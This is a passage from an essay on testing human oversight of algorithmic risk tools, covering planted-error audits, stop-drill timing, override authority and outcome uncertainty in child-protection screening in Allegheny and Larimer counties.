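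| Consequences for objectors | Managers | Whether people can object without damaging their careers | Too few people have objected, or the most fearful never did | A manager penalises someone for a reasonable objection made in good faith |

A test with planted errors must also include correct outputs, especially ones that look suspicious. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The test also needs enough errors to estimate how often a reviewer misses them. If she catches all 20 planted errors, her true miss rate could still be almost 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that she misses fewer than 5%, she would have to catch about 60 in a row.

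Planting errors in live work can be dangerous. A child-protection office cannot ethically send investigators to a family because of a score it falsified. It could add false scores to old reports and ask staff to decide them again, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people may behave differently when no real child is involved. The office should test supervisors the same way, by sending them a mix of good and bad objections.

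The average time in stop drills can look safe even when some stops come too late. Suppose a machine must stop within 60 seconds, and eight drills take 30 seconds and two take 80. The average is 40 seconds, but one stop in five is too late. The drills should include a night shift, a missing colleague and a broken telephone, since real emergencies often involve such conditions.

What counts as a successful refusal depends on the role. If an operator has a veto, her refusal should block the action by every route, including the service panel and a second request an hour later. An adviser can be overruled, so her objection succeeds if the person with authority saw it and considered it before deciding. In Allegheny County, an auditor could sample reports in which the screener recommended against the default and check what the supervisor decided. The published 61% figure does not separate the two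 roles.

Average answer times for escalations have a similar flaw, because they usually leave out requests that nobody answered. If supervisors answer 80 requests in two minutes each and never answer another 20, the reported average is two minutes even though 20% of requests went unanswered. The organisation should also compare the number of requests with the number of situations in which its rules require one, because a fall in requests may mean that staff have stopped expecting a reply.

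Written reasons for overrides help engineers find repeated faults, but asking people to explain only when they override, and not when they accept an output, discourages objections. Before acting on the reasons, the organisation should check whether a change would make the system more accurate or only more agreeable to its users. ICE recorded dissent carefully, and the government responded by changing the tool until staff objected less.

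The last test is the hardest to carry out statistically, because there may be only a handful of objectors. An organisation can still compare their appraisals, shifts and contract renewals with those of similar colleagues who did not object. Confidential interviews should include people who have never objected, because fear may have kept them silent. The most informative cases are overrides that turned out to be unnecessary, since few managers would punish someone for preventing an accident.

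### When nobody learns the right answer

All these calculations assume that somebody can eventually tell which outputs were wrong, but at a child-protection hotline often nobody can. If staff screen out a family, no investigator visits, so the county may never learn whether the child was in danger. Detention can hide the opposite kind of error, because a migrant in custody has no chance to show that he would have attended his hearing.

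The uncertainty can be large. Suppose that a tool flags 1,000 reports and staff investigate 610 of them, in line with Allegheny's 61%, and that 300 of these investigations lead to services for the family. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the other 390. The share of flags that were justified could be anywhere from 30%, if none of those families needed help and every override was right, to 69%, if all of them did and every override was wrong.

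A blind review can narrow this range. Experienced reviewers could read a random sample of 100 of the 390 reports without seeing the score or the original decision. If they would have investigated 25, about a quarter of the overrides look doubtful (roughly 17% to 33%, allowing for sampling error). Their judgment is independent of the tool and of the person who overrode it, though it may still be wrong about the family. They should also review some accepted flags, to check whether they would have investigated only about a quarter of those as well.

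Later events can also help, but they may be poor evidence of whether a child was safe. The tool's first version predicted, among other things, whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped this measure because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse. The current version predicts court-ordered removal from home, which the county's website describes as a child "experiencing harm". But a court may remove a child who would have been safe at home, or never hear about a child who was unsafe there.

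Different measures can also lead to different conclusions. The county's 2019 evaluation summary compared about 31,000 children from before the tool's introduction with about 34,000 from afterwards. With the tool, a larger share of investigated children needed further help, which suggests that staff were choosing cases better. But children whom staff screened out were just as likely as before to be reported again within two months, so there was no sign that staff were missing fewer children in need.

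Researchers knew which scores the faulty software had miscalculated, so they did not need to know the truth about each family to check whether staff resisted those scores. Any organisation that discovers such a fault should keep the records and run the same check. It tests only how well staff cope with miscalculated scores. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a family, and staff may be worse at recognising that.

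The strongest evidence would come from a trial of the authority to override. Where either procedure was acceptable, an agency could randomly assign some reports to screeners who decide alone and others to screeners who need a supervisor's approval, then compare what happened to all the children in each group. This would avoid having to judge any single override. The Larimer County trial did something similar with access to the score, and Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries. Admissions are useful because the child-protection agency does not decide them, but they are rare, so a trial needs many reports. Missile batteries and reactor control rooms have far too few real errors for such a trial, so evaluators have to use drills and planted errors instead.
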